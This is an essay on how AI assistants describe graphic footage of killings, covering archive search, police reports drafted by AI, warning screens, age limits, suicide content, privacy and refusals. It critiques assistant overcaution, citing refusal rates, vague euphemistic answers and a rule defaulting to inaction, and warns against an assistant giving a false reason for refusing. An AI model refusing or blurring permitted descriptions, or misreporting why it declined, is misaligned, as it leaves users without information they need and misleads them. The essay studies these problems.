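The assistant should also leave the legal verdict to a court. Whether a killing is a war crime can depend on facts the footage doesn't show, such as who the victim was. In Sakhanh's case, the argument was about whether the prisoners had had a trial, which the execution video couldn't settle. A model could misapply this rule by being vague about the violence. It should say "two men shoot a kneeling prisoner", which describes the act without a legal verdict, rather than "an incident involving detainees",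 which leaves out the shooting.

An assistant should treat captions as carefully as images. In September 2015 the American-led coalition fighting the Islamic State posted an aerial video on YouTube whose title described the destruction of a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi, watched it and recognised his own house and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. An assistant that summarised the video as "an airstrike destroys a car-bomb factory" would have repeated the coalition's claim as fact. It could instead have written "Explosions destroy two compounds, which the title identifies as a car-bomb factory", which would have been accurate both before and after Razzo's story became known.

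Sometimes an odd detail identifies the weapon. A silent video from Yemen in 2015 showed objects drifting down on parachutes, followed by explosions in mid-air. Human Rights Watch matched the parachutes and explosions to an American cluster munition, and the landscape to a village. Partly because of this evidence, the United States suspended deliveries of the weapon to Saudi Arabia in 2016. A description such as "bombs fall on a village" would have omitted the parachutes that helped identify the weapon.

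For a private user who has received such a video, the assistant might write: "At 0:42 a gun fires behind a kneeling man with bound hands, and he falls. I can't see who fired. A sign at 0:15 reads 'Al-Noor Pharmacy', which could help someone find the street. I suggest keeping the original file without trimming or re-saving it, and writing down who sent it to you and when." Most people who ask what happens in a clip don't need to know about the sign. The assistant should mention it if the user brings up a court or an investigation, or asks where the video comes from.

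### Searching a large archive

Archives have saved more footage than anyone can watch. If the Syrian Archive's 1.75 million YouTube videos averaged two minutes, watching them once would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work for one person. The archive had a team of six in 2017. If a model wrote even a rough description of each video, the team could use the descriptions to decide which videos to watch first.

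The closest measurements to this task come from moderation research. In ByteDance's caption test, closed models refused 12.9% of the time and often left out violent events. Newer models probably do better, but at that refusal rate, about 225,000 of the Syrian videos would have no description, probably including many that show the worst killings.

An archive can tolerate this if it uses the model to find videos and never to discard them. It should mark a refusal as "not described", because an empty field could be mistaken for "nothing happens". It should also have people watch a random sample of the videos the model classified as harmless, to estimate how much it misses in that particular war. A developer could help by giving verified investigators a version that doesn't refuse to describe lawful footage of violence.

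### Police reports drafted from body cameras

American police already use AI to write reports on recorded events, and courts see those reports. Axon, which dominates the body camera market, sells a program called Draft One. An officer selects a recording, the software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. Murphy and O'Brien (2024) wrote in *Cops are using AI to write reports* that police in Oklahoma City were using it by August 2024.

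According to Axon's product card, the officer must review the draft, fill in the blanks and sign off on its accuracy. A sample traffic stop report in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes an instruction to insert the justification for giving a warning instead of a citation. Leaving a visible gap is much better than inventing a reason. But the wording implies that the officer had a justification, and someone who didn't may feel obliged to think of one. "Add your reason, if you had one" would be safer.

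The bigger weakness is that the draft depends on sound. EFF, an American digital-rights group, quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who pointed out that the software can't include what officers saw but didn't mention. If an officer silently notices a knife on a car seat, the knife won't be in the draft. A transcript also favours whoever talks most. If an officer shouts "Stop resisting!" at a man who is lying still, a report based on the sound could record that the man resisted, even though the images might contradict the officer.

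Axon also lets officers combine transcripts from several cameras in one draft. This can fill gaps, but it can also make it unclear who saw what, and an officer may sign for something only a colleague witnessed. Each sentence in the draft should link to the recording and timestamp it came from.

Officers in at least some places correct the drafts. The criminologist Ian Adams compared start and filing times for reports in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had Draft One. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* says he found no time savings, because officers spent so long cutting irrelevant material, fixing mistakes and adding important facts the draft had missed. The result is disappointing for a product meant to save time, but it is reassuring that Manchester's officers correct their drafts. If Draft One saves a department hours, the department should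 check whether its officers are reading the drafts.

Supervisors probably won't notice if an officer hasn't compared an AI draft with the video, because a polished draft looks the same either way. ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience in approving reports, judged 80 reports, 20 of them from Draft One. The officers did no better than chance at identifying which reports were written with AI.

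Civil-liberties groups object mainly because so much depends on these reports. ACLU (2024) notes that a police report is often the only official account of an incident and affects decisions about guilt and punishment. Some prosecutors have been wary too. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it wouldn't accept reports written with AI because officers might overlook an error and certify a false statement.

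Axon replies in its *Resource Center* that reports don't generally serve as direct evidence, that officers often use them to refresh their memory before testifying, and that the footage remains available for anyone who wants to check. The availability of the footage is a strong point, and an advantage over a report written from memory with no camera. But if an officer refreshes a fading memory with a draft that contains a mistake, the mistake can still reach the court as testimony, and the officer may sincerely believe it.

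California passed a law in 2025 that requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report and to keep the first draft. With both versions, a defence lawyer can see whether the officer or the software added the knife. Police could reduce the risk to memory by having officers record their own short account before they open the draft. They could then check the video wherever the account and the draft differ.

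## Warnings, blurring and age limits

When a platform keeps graphic footage up, it can still control how people come across it. Warning screens usually combine a blur, a line of text and a button that reveals the image. The platform can also stop a video from playing automatically, hide it from users under 18, or leave it out of recommendations, as Meta did with the restored video from Al-Shifa Hospital. Some platforms let users set their own limit. Instagram's *Updates to the Sensitive Content Control* describes three settings, "More", "Standard" and "Less", and users under 18 can't choose "More".

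An assistant that answers in text has nothing to blur, but its developer could easily add a warning about disturbing content to the start of every answer about violence. Evidence from platforms suggests that this would do little good.

### How platforms handled the Kirk video

Most big platforms had rules that covered the video of Charlie Kirk's killing. X bans "excessively gory" media and asks people to put violent content behind a warning label, according to Deccan Herald. Meta's rules allowed the video. Fox Business' *Social media giants scramble to control Charlie Kirk assassination videos* reports that Meta was labelling copies as "sensitive" and limiting them to adults, while Reddit was removing the videos and banning new uploads.

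YouTube removed some clips that lacked context and restricted others to signed-in adults. Fox News reported that viewers had to click "Continue" before some of the restricted clips played. YouTube also featured news reports more prominently on its homepage and in search results, according to Fortune (2025).

Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, explained that many platforms let such videos stay up at first because they are newsworthy, and that these exemptions leave a lot of room for interpretation. In an earlier case, for example, a gunman killed a Mexican candidate, José Alfredo Cabrera Barrientos, on the last day of campaigning in 2024. The Oversight Board reviewed four posts of the video, two of which Meta had kept up behind warning screens and two of which it had removed. In one of the removed posts, the user mentioned that an uncensored version was on Telegram,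 which is a good reason to remove it. The other had a caption about who the victims were, much as a news report would.

After Kirk's death, people saw worse in their feeds than the rules suggest. CNN explained that X, TikTok and Facebook play videos automatically as users scroll, unless the platform has restricted them. A new clip has no restriction yet, so it plays before users can decide whether to watch. Videos of the shooting appeared almost at once, from several angles and in slow motion, and the Daily Herald's *Widespread availability of graphic Charlie Kirk shooting video shows content moderation challenges* reported that some of the millions who watched hadn't wanted to. The next morning, CNN found such clips among the top results for Kirk's name on Instagram. Nearly two days after the shooting, Semafor still found copies, many unlabeled, on X, Bluesky and Meta's Threads.

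The changes that YouTube and Meta described that week applied to particular clips and to the ranking of news. They did not change autoplay, which caused much of the harm. A platform could turn off autoplay for every video about a shooting in the first few hours, including harmless ones. Those videos would lose some views, but fewer people would accidentally watch a man die as they scrolled.

Like autoplay, AI assistants can show people graphic material they didn't ask for. Most people who get a description have asked for one, but an AI summary above search results also reaches people who only typed a name, and Grok's replies on X can appear to people who never asked Grok anything. These answers should give the least detail that is still accurate, for example, "Charlie Kirk died after a gunman shot him at Utah Valley University."

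### What warnings do

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2022) combined the results of 12 studies of warnings about distressing material. It expressed each effect as d, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | d | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
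| Avoiding the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Distress while waiting for it | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Understanding it, in teaching | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means the average person with a warning felt worse beforehand than about two-thirds of people without one. The interval is wide, so the extra distress could be anything from slight to substantial. People who got a warning felt no better afterwards than those who didn't. The published version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023), adds that in some circumstances a warning made people more likely to engage with the material.

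The studies had more than 7,000 participants in total. Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* notes that 142 of the 144 results came from samples that included trauma survivors. This weakens the objection that the studies tested only people without trauma, though a sample may include too few survivors to support conclusions about them.

People don't seem to use warnings to avoid content outside the laboratory either. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a week-long diary study of 261 people aged 17 to 25. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway, and said they were curious. YouTube's examples of banned videos include crash footage titled "Warning: Lots of blood", where the warning serves as an advertisement.

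Users may well say yes if a developer asks whether they want warnings. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, found that German students favoured warnings, but that the students' beliefs about the effects of warnings didn't match the evidence.

### Instagram's screens

Three experiments in *A nervous wait* (2023) tested the screens. In the first, 263 Americans spent five minutes on a mock Instagram feed and could uncover any screened image or skip it. On average, they uncovered 71% of the screened images they came to, and just over half of the participants uncovered every one.

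In the second experiment, participants could not choose to uncover the pictures. Half of the 203 participants saw 20 blurred pictures with warnings, and the rest saw plain grey boxes. Anxiety rose in the warning group (d = 0.39) and stayed level in the other (d = 0.02), so the warning screens caused some anxiety even though nobody saw the pictures underneath.

In the third, 220 people saw 20 unpleasant images, with or without a screen before each one. Anxiety rose by similar amounts in both groups, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about six to one. The evidence on negative mood was much weaker, at about two to one.

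These results are evidence against the idea that a warning prepares people, but weaker evidence against the idea that it gives them a choice. In the first experiment, people left 29% of the screened images covered. A feed without screens would have shown them those images even though they preferred to skip them. The third experiment couldn't detect this benefit because it showed the images whether or not anyone wanted to see them.

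For an assistant, the wording of the warning screen matters most. In *Beyond the blur*, Simister (2024) found that people's most strongly endorsed reason for uncovering an image was to get information. They uncovered images less often when the screen told them what the image showed. Instagram's warning that a photo "may contain graphic or violent content" leaves people wondering what the photo shows.

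However, in *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), screens with detailed descriptions caused more anxiety than screens with no description, while screens with brief descriptions did not. Most people who saw a single screen still uncovered it. A brief description can help people decide whether to look, but it didn't change how much the image upset those who did.

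### Blur and greyscale

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey, in the hope that the work will hurt them less. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested this on 309 people recruited online. Each judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, against Facebook's rules. One group saw the originals, one saw them in grey and one saw them blurred.

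The blurred group and the group that saw the originals didn't differ reliably in mood, anxiety or how often the images came back to them while they read science articles afterwards. For negative mood, the data favoured no difference by about 20 to one. The blurred group reported about 42% more of these intrusive memories, but chance could explain the gap.

In a second study, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and those who chose blur or grey did no better. Few participants in either study had worked as moderators, and viewing 32 images in one sitting is very different from viewing such images for a year. The blur was also light, because people had to recognise what they were judging, so the results don't apply to a screen that hides an image completely.

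Earlier trials gave mixed results. In one that Lewitzka and colleagues describe, 76 working moderators viewed unmodified images for two weeks and then grey ones for two weeks, and their positive mood improved. Another 37 did the same with blurred images, and their positive mood fell, perhaps because they found the blur frustrating. Neither change affected negative mood. In another trial, people who could adjust the blur with a slider ended in a better mood than people who saw the originals, while people with a fixed blur ended in about the same mood. This is modest evidence that control over how much detail people see matters more than the blur.

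Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people may imagine what they can't see. Participants in the blurred condition reported putting "a lot" of effort into imagining the missing details. Vague descriptions could have the same effect. If the woman asking about her brother's street reads only that "a distressing incident occurs", she will probably imagine the worst. An assistant would spare her that by writing "Two men fight, and both walk away".

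### Watching for hours

The harm from graphic footage may depend on how much of it people watch. In *It matters what you see*, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) review two decades of research on coverage of violence, including their own survey of 4,675 Americans after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. Following the coverage for six or more hours a day predicted acute stress more strongly than having been at the bombings. People who saw bloody images more often also had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later, even after the researchers adjusted for hours of coverage.

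*Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* found a similar pattern after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. Each additional unit on its scale of exposure to gory videos was associated with 26% higher odds of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) (confidence interval 8% to 47%).

These studies can't establish that the images caused the distress, because frightened people may also seek out more footage. Holman and colleagues found that Americans who had watched part of an Islamic State beheading video had more experience of violence and more fear of terrorism than those who hadn't. But the researchers often had records of people's mental health from before the event, and viewing was still linked to distress after they adjusted for it, so frightened people's viewing habits probably don't fully explain the link.

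If long exposure causes the harm, an assistant can help by shortening it. Someone who asks about the same shooting for the fifth time in an evening is probably looking for news. The assistant can say, "The police haven't announced anything since you asked at 8 p.m.," which lets them put the phone down in a way that another description of the clip doesn't.

### Is a description gentler than the footage?

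The most closely related experiments give little support to the assumption that reading about a wound is easier than seeing one, though much of the case for letting assistants describe violence rests on it. Holman and colleagues list written depictions among the open questions.

In *I see what you're saying* (2010), Julie Krans and colleagues had 86 people listen to a report of a traumatic event, and listeners later had intrusive mental images of scenes they had never seen. In *Can Listening to a Verbal Trauma Report Induce Intrusions?* (2024), Daniels, Thielemann and Borg repeated the experiment with 61 people, mostly students, who heard nearly 12 minutes about the aftermath of road accidents. Those who only listened recorded 3.5 intrusive memories on average over the next week. Their anxiety rose from 36 to 43 on a 20-to-80 scale.

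Daniels and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Krans's group that compared listening to a description of an event with watching it. The listeners had about as many intrusive memories as the viewers.

In the listening experiments, however, the researchers told people to imagine the scenes. Daniels and colleagues had them close their eyes and picture each accident as if they were there. Two plain sentences on a screen give a reader much less to take in. The claim that a short written answer is gentler than the clip is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for "a car hits a cyclist, who doesn't get up", but poor for ten minutes of vivid narration, especially if the assistant reads it aloud. A blind user who wants the full account should still get it, but in parts, with a chance to stop between them.

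### A short statement and a choice

Developers should therefore drop routine warnings such as "The following may be disturbing," which make people anxious without telling them what the footage shows. For most questions, the first sentence of the answer can warn people as well as a good warning screen would: "A gunman shoots a man who is giving a speech, and the man dies." The assistant can then add, "I can describe the injuries if you need them." People who wanted only the outcome already have it, and they read about the injuries only if they choose to.

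The offer belongs only where there is more to tell. If someone asks whether the man survived, "No, he died that day" is complete.

A separate warning makes sense when the violence would come as a surprise. Suppose a user uploads a street video and asks what model the red car is, and there is a body on the pavement behind it. The assistant can answer the question and add, "The video also shows a person lying on the ground, possibly dead, from 0:20," because the user may be about to show the clip to somebody else. An assistant that speaks through a kitchen speaker should also ask the user before describing a killing, because it can't tell who else is in the room.

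### Viewers under 18

An age limit works only if the platform knows how old people are. According to Fortune, Meta kept the Kirk video from users who say they are under 18. A 13-year-old who had entered a false birth year could therefore watch it.

Lawmakers have begun to apply age limits to assistants as well. In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that took effect in March 2026. The codes are meant to keep children away from pornography, high-impact violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and they cover AI companion chatbots as well as social media. It is less clear how they apply to a general assistant that describes a news clip.

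In Britain, the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children have applied since July 2025. Services must keep all children from material that promotes suicide or self-harm or gives instructions for it. For real or realistic serious violence, they must protect the age groups at risk. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content. Grok's public replies on X fit that description, but a private chat about an uploaded file may not.

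OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. Under them, its models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek help from people they know, and take extra care with self-harm and graphic content. The October 2026 rewrite may have changed the wording. OpenAI had also promised ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information", which matters at least as much to a frightened teenager as to an adult.

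These rules don't justify refusing to tell a teenager what happened. A fifteen-year-old who asks "Was that real?" about a clip that played in her feed has already seen a man die. The assistant could write: "Yes, it was real. A gunman shot and killed Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Lots of people saw that video without meaning to. You can turn off autoplay in your settings, and it may help to talk to someone you trust about it." For younger users, the assistant should leave out the injuries even if they ask, and tell them it is doing so. A teenager studying the Holocaust or a recent war needs more detail, and the assistant can describe what was done to people without dwelling on their bodies.

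### Suicide and self-harm

The rule on detail should be stricter for footage of suicide than for footage of attacks, because the evidence for imitation is much stronger. In a 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by 13% after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. An assistant's answer reaches far fewer people than those reports did, perhaps only one, but that person has just been watching footage of a suicide.

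In its guidance on reporting suicide, the World Health Organization asks journalists not to describe the method, name the location, or use footage or links, and to say where people can find help. An assistant can follow nearly all of this and still be truthful: "The video shows a man ending his life. He is alone, and nobody else is hurt. I've left out how he did it. If this has brought up difficult thoughts, you can call or text 988 in the United States at any time."

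Here the assistant shouldn't make its usual offer to describe more. If a relative asks how the person in the video died, it can name the general means. It shouldn't give anyone the equipment, the amounts, the preparation or how long it took, even though the user has the video, because a clear written description can be easier to follow than the footage. The same limit applies to self-harm, where "she cuts her arm" is enough. A coroner's investigator who needs more detail should have a verified account.

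When a viewer writes "I can't stop seeing it", the assistant should offer support rather than a summary. It can say that this is a common reaction, advise against watching the clip again, and ask whether someone can keep them company. Simister found that telling people to distract themselves or think about an image differently reduced their distress, so the assistant can reasonably suggest a walk or a familiar film. If the images keep coming back for weeks, the person should see a doctor.

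If the viewer writes "I understand why he did it", the assistant should stop discussing the video and ask directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Research hasn't found that asking puts the idea into people's heads. If the answer is yes, the assistant should ask whether they are in immediate danger, urge them to call a crisis line or the emergency services, and help them work out who could be with them tonight.

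Sometimes the person in danger is in the video. A boy might upload a clip that a friend sent him ten minutes ago, showing fresh cuts on her arm, and ask whether they look serious. The assistant can't judge that from a few frames. It should tell him to call emergency services if she is bleeding heavily or may hurt herself again, and to get an adult to her now, even if she asked him to keep it secret.

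## Putting the answer together

Most videos contain no violence, and an assistant can simply summarise them. When a clip shows a killing, the assistant should make six decisions in the same order every time.

| Decision | What the assistant goes by | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal block | A filter's check of the file, before the model receives it | Whether the model sees the footage at all |
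| 2. Purpose and audience | The request, any known age, and who else will read or hear the answer | Whether to do what the person asks, and for whom to write |
| 3. Level of detail | What this person needs in order to understand the event | How much the answer includes about injuries |
| 4. People shown | Who is already publicly named, and whom a name could hurt | Names and identifying details |
| 5. Certainty | The frames, the sound, the caption and any reports | Verbs, caveats, or a second look at the video |
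| 6. Help offered | What the person may need next | A closing offer or suggestion |

The filter comes first because no explanation from a user makes an illegal file lawful to process. The assistant considers purpose before detail because whether a wound is worth describing depends on what the answer is for. It checks its certainty late because it only has to check what it plans to include. If it can't tell at that point whether a man fell or somebody pushed him, it should load more frames and decide again.

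Once the assistant has agreed to describe a clip, later decisions can shorten or qualify the answer, but they can't remove the main event. If somebody dies in the clip, the description has to include the death. Developers should write this rule down, because other rules may lead the model to say nothing. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, for example, has the model default to inaction when two root rules conflict, which would leave a person who asked whether anyone was killed without an answer.

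### Wording from newsrooms and audio describers

Reporters describe violence in words every day. Reuters' *Standards & Values* contains the sentence "We do not sanitise violence", but it also bars graphic detail that is gratuitous or meant to shock. Reuters journalists must consider whether a detail is needed to understand what happened. One reason is that graphic material can overwhelm people until they stop taking in the facts. A reader who has just pictured a head wound may miss the more important fact that the victim's hands were tied.

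Guidance for people who describe video to blind audiences also warns against leaving out violence. Joe Clark, a writer on accessibility, tells describers, "Do not censor." But the American Council of the Blind's *ADP Standards* acknowledges that describers have to leave out most of the picture for lack of time. Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* tells them to skip images that aren't vital to the scene.

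Reporters and describers therefore both cut details that don't matter, but neither cuts a detail just because it is unpleasant. A description of a shooting video can leave out a parked bicycle, for example, but it has to include the gunshot.

The ban on censoring isn't universal, though. University of Hawaii's *AD Conventions (Principles)* cites a comparison of guidelines from six countries, some of which didn't address censorship. Much of this guidance is also about entertainment, in which a director chose every shot. Netflix's test is what viewers need for "understanding or enjoyment", but only understanding makes sense as a test for footage of a real killing.

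The guidelines in that comparison do agree on style. They recommend simple phrases, varied verbs and objective adjectives. Reuters similarly warns against words that exaggerate, such as "flood" when describing immigrants. An assistant following this advice would say "shoots" rather than "guns down in cold blood".

Newsrooms also adjust the level of detail to the audience. John Daniszewski, who oversaw standards at the Associated Press (AP), told the journalism institute Poynter (2023) that AP is less restrictive with footage it sends to other newsrooms, because they can apply their own standards. AP often keeps graphic images out of material that goes straight to the public. British broadcasters, including the BBC, follow a code that counts the service and the time of broadcast as part of the context for violent material (Ofcom, *Section two*). Ofcom has also drafted separate rules for what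 the BBC puts online, the *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), and their first section is about protecting under-18s.

A broadcaster has to guess who is watching at 6 p.m. An assistant has the person's actual question, which is usually a better guide.

### A 90-second clip

To take an invented example, suppose someone uploads a phone video captioned "Army executes civilian in Darvok, 3 May".

| Time | Picture | Sound |
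|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:34 | A man in a grey sweater kneels facing a wall, with his hands tied behind him. Three soldiers stand nearby, next to a white pickup marked "417". | At 0:21 a voice off camera asks his name. He gives it, and the name of his village. |
| 0:35–0:45 | A soldier with a red armband walks up behind him and points a rifle at the back of his head. The man falls forward. | One shot, at 0:44 |
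| 0:46–1:05 | The camera points at the ground. | A second shot, at 0:52 |
| 1:06–1:30 | The man lies face down and doesn't move. There is blood around his head. | Somebody laughs |

The filter finds nothing illegal, so the file goes to the model, which receives one frame per second and all the sound. No frame shows the rifle's flash. The assistant has to infer the shooting from the raised rifle, the bang and the fall, which is safe to do here. It doesn't have enough evidence to say what the second shot hit. A web search finds no report of the killing.

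### Five people ask about it

The first person gives no reason and asks, "What happens in this video?" The assistant could answer:

> A man in military uniform shoots a detained man, who is kneeling with his hands tied, from behind at close range. The detained man falls and doesn't move again, so he is probably dead. The caption says this happened in Darvok on May 3, but I haven't found a report that confirms it. I can describe any part in more detail.

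The killing is in the first sentence, so someone who stops there still knows the main fact. The assistant writes "a man in military uniform" because people outside the military can wear a uniform too. It leaves out the blood, the laugh and the prisoner's name because this person can understand what happened without them. Some news outlets did something similar with the Charlie Kirk video. MTSU's *News outlets were careful with explicit Charlie Kirk imagery* describes a version on TMZ in which the shot is audible but Kirk's upper body is blurred.

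The second person is blind and asks for a full description.

> This video shows a killing. A man in a grey sweater kneels facing a wall, with his hands tied behind his back. Three men in camouflage stand near him. The first voice asks his name. A man with a red armband walks up behind him and points a rifle at the back of his head. At the first shot, the kneeling man falls forward. The camera is pointing at the ground during the second shot, so the video doesn't show what it hit. The last 25 seconds show his body. Would you like me to describe that too?

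This user can already hear two shots and a laugh but lacks the picture, so the assistant describes what is on screen at each sound. Netflix likewise tells describers not to spend time on details the audience can get from the dialogue. The answer includes the armband and the tied hands because the first rule in DCMP's *Audio Description Tip Sheet*, a guide for people who describe educational videos, is "Describe what you see".

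The question at the end lets him decide whether to hear more, as sighted viewers can look away before the camera returns to the body. If he says yes, the assistant tells him about the blood. A sighted person who asked for a full description should get the same answer.

The third person is a war-crimes investigator who wants a timed log.

> 0:21: A voice off camera asks the kneeling man's name. He gives a name and a village, which I've transcribed below.
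> 0:35: A man with a red armband walks up behind him.
> 0:44: The man with the armband is pointing a rifle at the back of his head. I hear a shot, and the kneeling man falls forward.
> 0:52: I hear a second shot while the camera points at the ground. I can't tell who fired or at what.
> 1:06: The man lies face down, not moving, with blood around his head. Someone laughs off camera. The door of a white pickup reads "417".
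> I had one image per second, so the times of visible events may be off by a second.

The wording separates observation from inference, as evidence requires. The second shot has its own line because it could be a second killing. The number on the pickup might help identify a unit, and the laugh might help show the attitude of the men present. The assistant doesn't have to verify that the person is an investigator, because everything in the log is already in the file.

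The fourth person has an account that gives her age as 14. She writes, "is this real?? what did he do".

> The video shows a man in uniform shooting a man whose hands are tied, and the man who was shot probably died. I haven't found a reliable report that it's real or fake. The video doesn't show why the prisoner was being held. Soldiers aren't allowed to shoot a prisoner without a trial, whatever he has done. I've left out the details of his injuries. You don't have to watch it again, and if it stays on your mind, it may help to talk to an adult you trust.

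The assistant tells her about the death but doesn't describe the blood, in line with the stricter treatment of injuries for younger users. Her second question assumes that the man did something to deserve this, so the assistant tells her what the law is. It doesn't say whether this particular killing was lawful, since the clip can't show whether there was a trial. The answer is also short. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) warns in its *Guidance Note on Reporting on Terrorism* that too much information can cause as much anxiety as too little.

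The fifth person uploads this clip with eleven others and asks for the exact time of each death so he can cut them together with comic music.

> I can't help turn people's deaths into a comedy reel. I can tell you what happens in any of these clips, or help you find out where one was filmed.

The assistant gave the investigator the time of death but withholds the same information from this man because it is declining to help make his reel. It can take his stated purpose at face value, because nobody gains anything by pretending to want a comedy about executions. Next time he may get the times by leaving out the joke, but that matters little, since he has the clips and could find the moments himself. It would matter more if the assistant could edit video, because it would then be making the reel. Such an assistant should also consider the music and captions he asks it to add.

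### Too vague and too lurid

A bad answer to the first person might read:

> The video depicts a tense encounter between military personnel and a civilian, which ends in tragedy. Some viewers may find it upsetting.

The reader can't tell that anyone died, or who did what to whom. "Encounter between" suggests that both sides took part, when one of them was tied up. The answer also states as fact the caption's claim that the man was a civilian, which isn't visible in the footage.

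The opposite mistake might read:

> A soldier executes a terrified man by shooting him in the head. Blood spreads across the dust while his killers laugh.

This answer is gorier but leaves out facts. It describes the skull and the man's expression, which no frame shows, and turns one laugh from an unknown person into a group of killers cackling. It also omits the tied hands. A developer could catch many answers like this by checking each adjective against the frames, which would flag "ruthless" but allow "grey".

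### Names and faces

Four people appear in the clip, and the assistant named none of them in its first answer. It can name someone when a court, the police or a reliable news report has already named them, and it should say which source did, as in "Prosecutors have charged a sergeant, whom they name as...". It can also name a public figure whose identity is clear from the setting, such as a president speaking in parliament.

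The prisoner's name is audible, so the assistant can give it to a user who asks privately, but should normally keep it out of public replies. Daniszewski told Poynter that AP editors avoid showing prisoners in ways that benefit their captors, though they occasionally make exceptions to establish that someone is alive. That exception wouldn't apply here, because the prisoner is probably dead.

The duty of care extends to people who have died. RTDNA's *Graphic Content*, written for American broadcast journalists, points out that its code's call for respect and dignity makes no distinction between the living and the dead. A CBS News executive told Poynter that the network might blur the faces of people who have been killed. The nearest equivalent in a public text answer is to leave out a scar or tattoo that relatives could use to recognise the dead person.

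According to the BSA, victims receiving medical treatment can reasonably expect privacy even in a public place, though the public interest sometimes outweighs that privacy. If the clip went on to show a medic treating a wounded bystander, the assistant could describe the treatment without describing the bystander's face.

The soldier's face is clearly visible, and many viewers will want to know who he is, but the assistant shouldn't try to identify him from it. A face-matching system that searched 10 million photos and wrongly matched only one stranger in 100,000 would still return about 100 strangers. Even if the soldier's photo were among the matches, a match picked at random would have less than a 1% chance of being him. Ranking the matches by similarity helps, but it also means a wrong answer will look a lot like him.

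Such errors have already hurt people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software had matched a security-camera still to his driving licence photo. A stranger whom an assistant linked to this execution could face worse than a wrongful arrest, and so could his family. Even a correct match might lead to revenge against relatives who had nothing to do with the killing.

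If the soldier's name tape is legible, the assistant can tell the investigator that it reads "Maren", which is an observation about the uniform. The assistant should leave the name out of a public reply, which thousands of people may share.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model must not give out private information about people, even when it is somewhere online, and should cite sources for personal data where possible. Mowshowitz notes that in the October 2026 version, OpenAI puts more emphasis on private personal information when explaining the purpose of its root rules.

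### How to decline

When the assistant withholds something, it should say what and why, then offer the help it can give. If the investigator asks who the soldier is, it could write: "I can't identify him from his face, because a wrong match could put an innocent man in danger. I can list the markings on his uniform and the pickup, which may help you trace the unit."

OpenAI calls this approach "safe completion" and says its models have preferred it to flat refusals in most cases since GPT-5. The model briefly explains why it can't answer in full, then helps as far as it can, without lecturing. OpenAI lists "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" as a bad refusal, because it could sound judgmental. That tone would be especially hurtful to someone asking about a dead relative.

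The reason an assistant gives for not describing a video has to be true. If it tells the blind user "I can't view videos" after processing the file and deciding not to describe it, he may think the upload failed and waste an hour trying again. If a filter blocked the file before it reached the model, the model has no information about why, so the developer's software has to supply the message. For child abuse filters, the message should stay general, since a precise reason could help people get around the check.

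### Reasons and appeals

Platform users in Europe have a legal right to much of this. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting company that removes or restricts someone's post must normally send a statement of reasons. The company has to explain the facts behind the decision, which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the result. All but the smaller platforms must also accept free complaints for at least six months, and they can't rely on software alone to decide them. A user who loses can turn to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

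A refusal to describe a clip probably falls outside these rules, because the user's file stays where it was. An account ban over an upload is closer to what the Act covers, at least if the assistant counts as a hosting service.

Someone whose assistant refuses can reword the question, try another assistant or press a feedback button. Rewording takes seconds, so it suits a woman worried about her brother much better than a six-month complaints window. But it works better for people who know the right phrases, and the developer may never learn that the first answer was wrong. Google encourages feedback on Gemini and offers tools for reporting content for removal, but of the two, only feedback is meant for someone whose answer left out too much.

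Developers could add a "Check this refusal" button that sends the same clip and question, but not the first model's refusal, to a second model, which would answer within seconds. A person could review some of the cases in which the two models disagreed, but only with the user's permission, because the clip may show the user's own family. The developer could then publish how often the first refusal was wrong.

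People can't appeal an omission they don't know about. An uploader can see that a post is gone, but someone who reads about a "tense encounter" can't tell that the assistant left out an execution. The assistant therefore has to say in its answer that it left something out.

### A test for developers

A developer could test whether an assistant makes these decisions well by having different people ask it about the same clips. Because the footage stays the same, any difference between the answers comes from the asker, the wording or chance.

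The developer might start with 50 lawful clips of killings. Famous footage is a poor choice, because the model's training data may include news reports about it. For each clip, two people would independently write down which facts every answer must include, which injuries to mention only on request, whom the assistant may name and what can't be determined from the clip. They would settle their disagreements before the developer ran any model on the clip.

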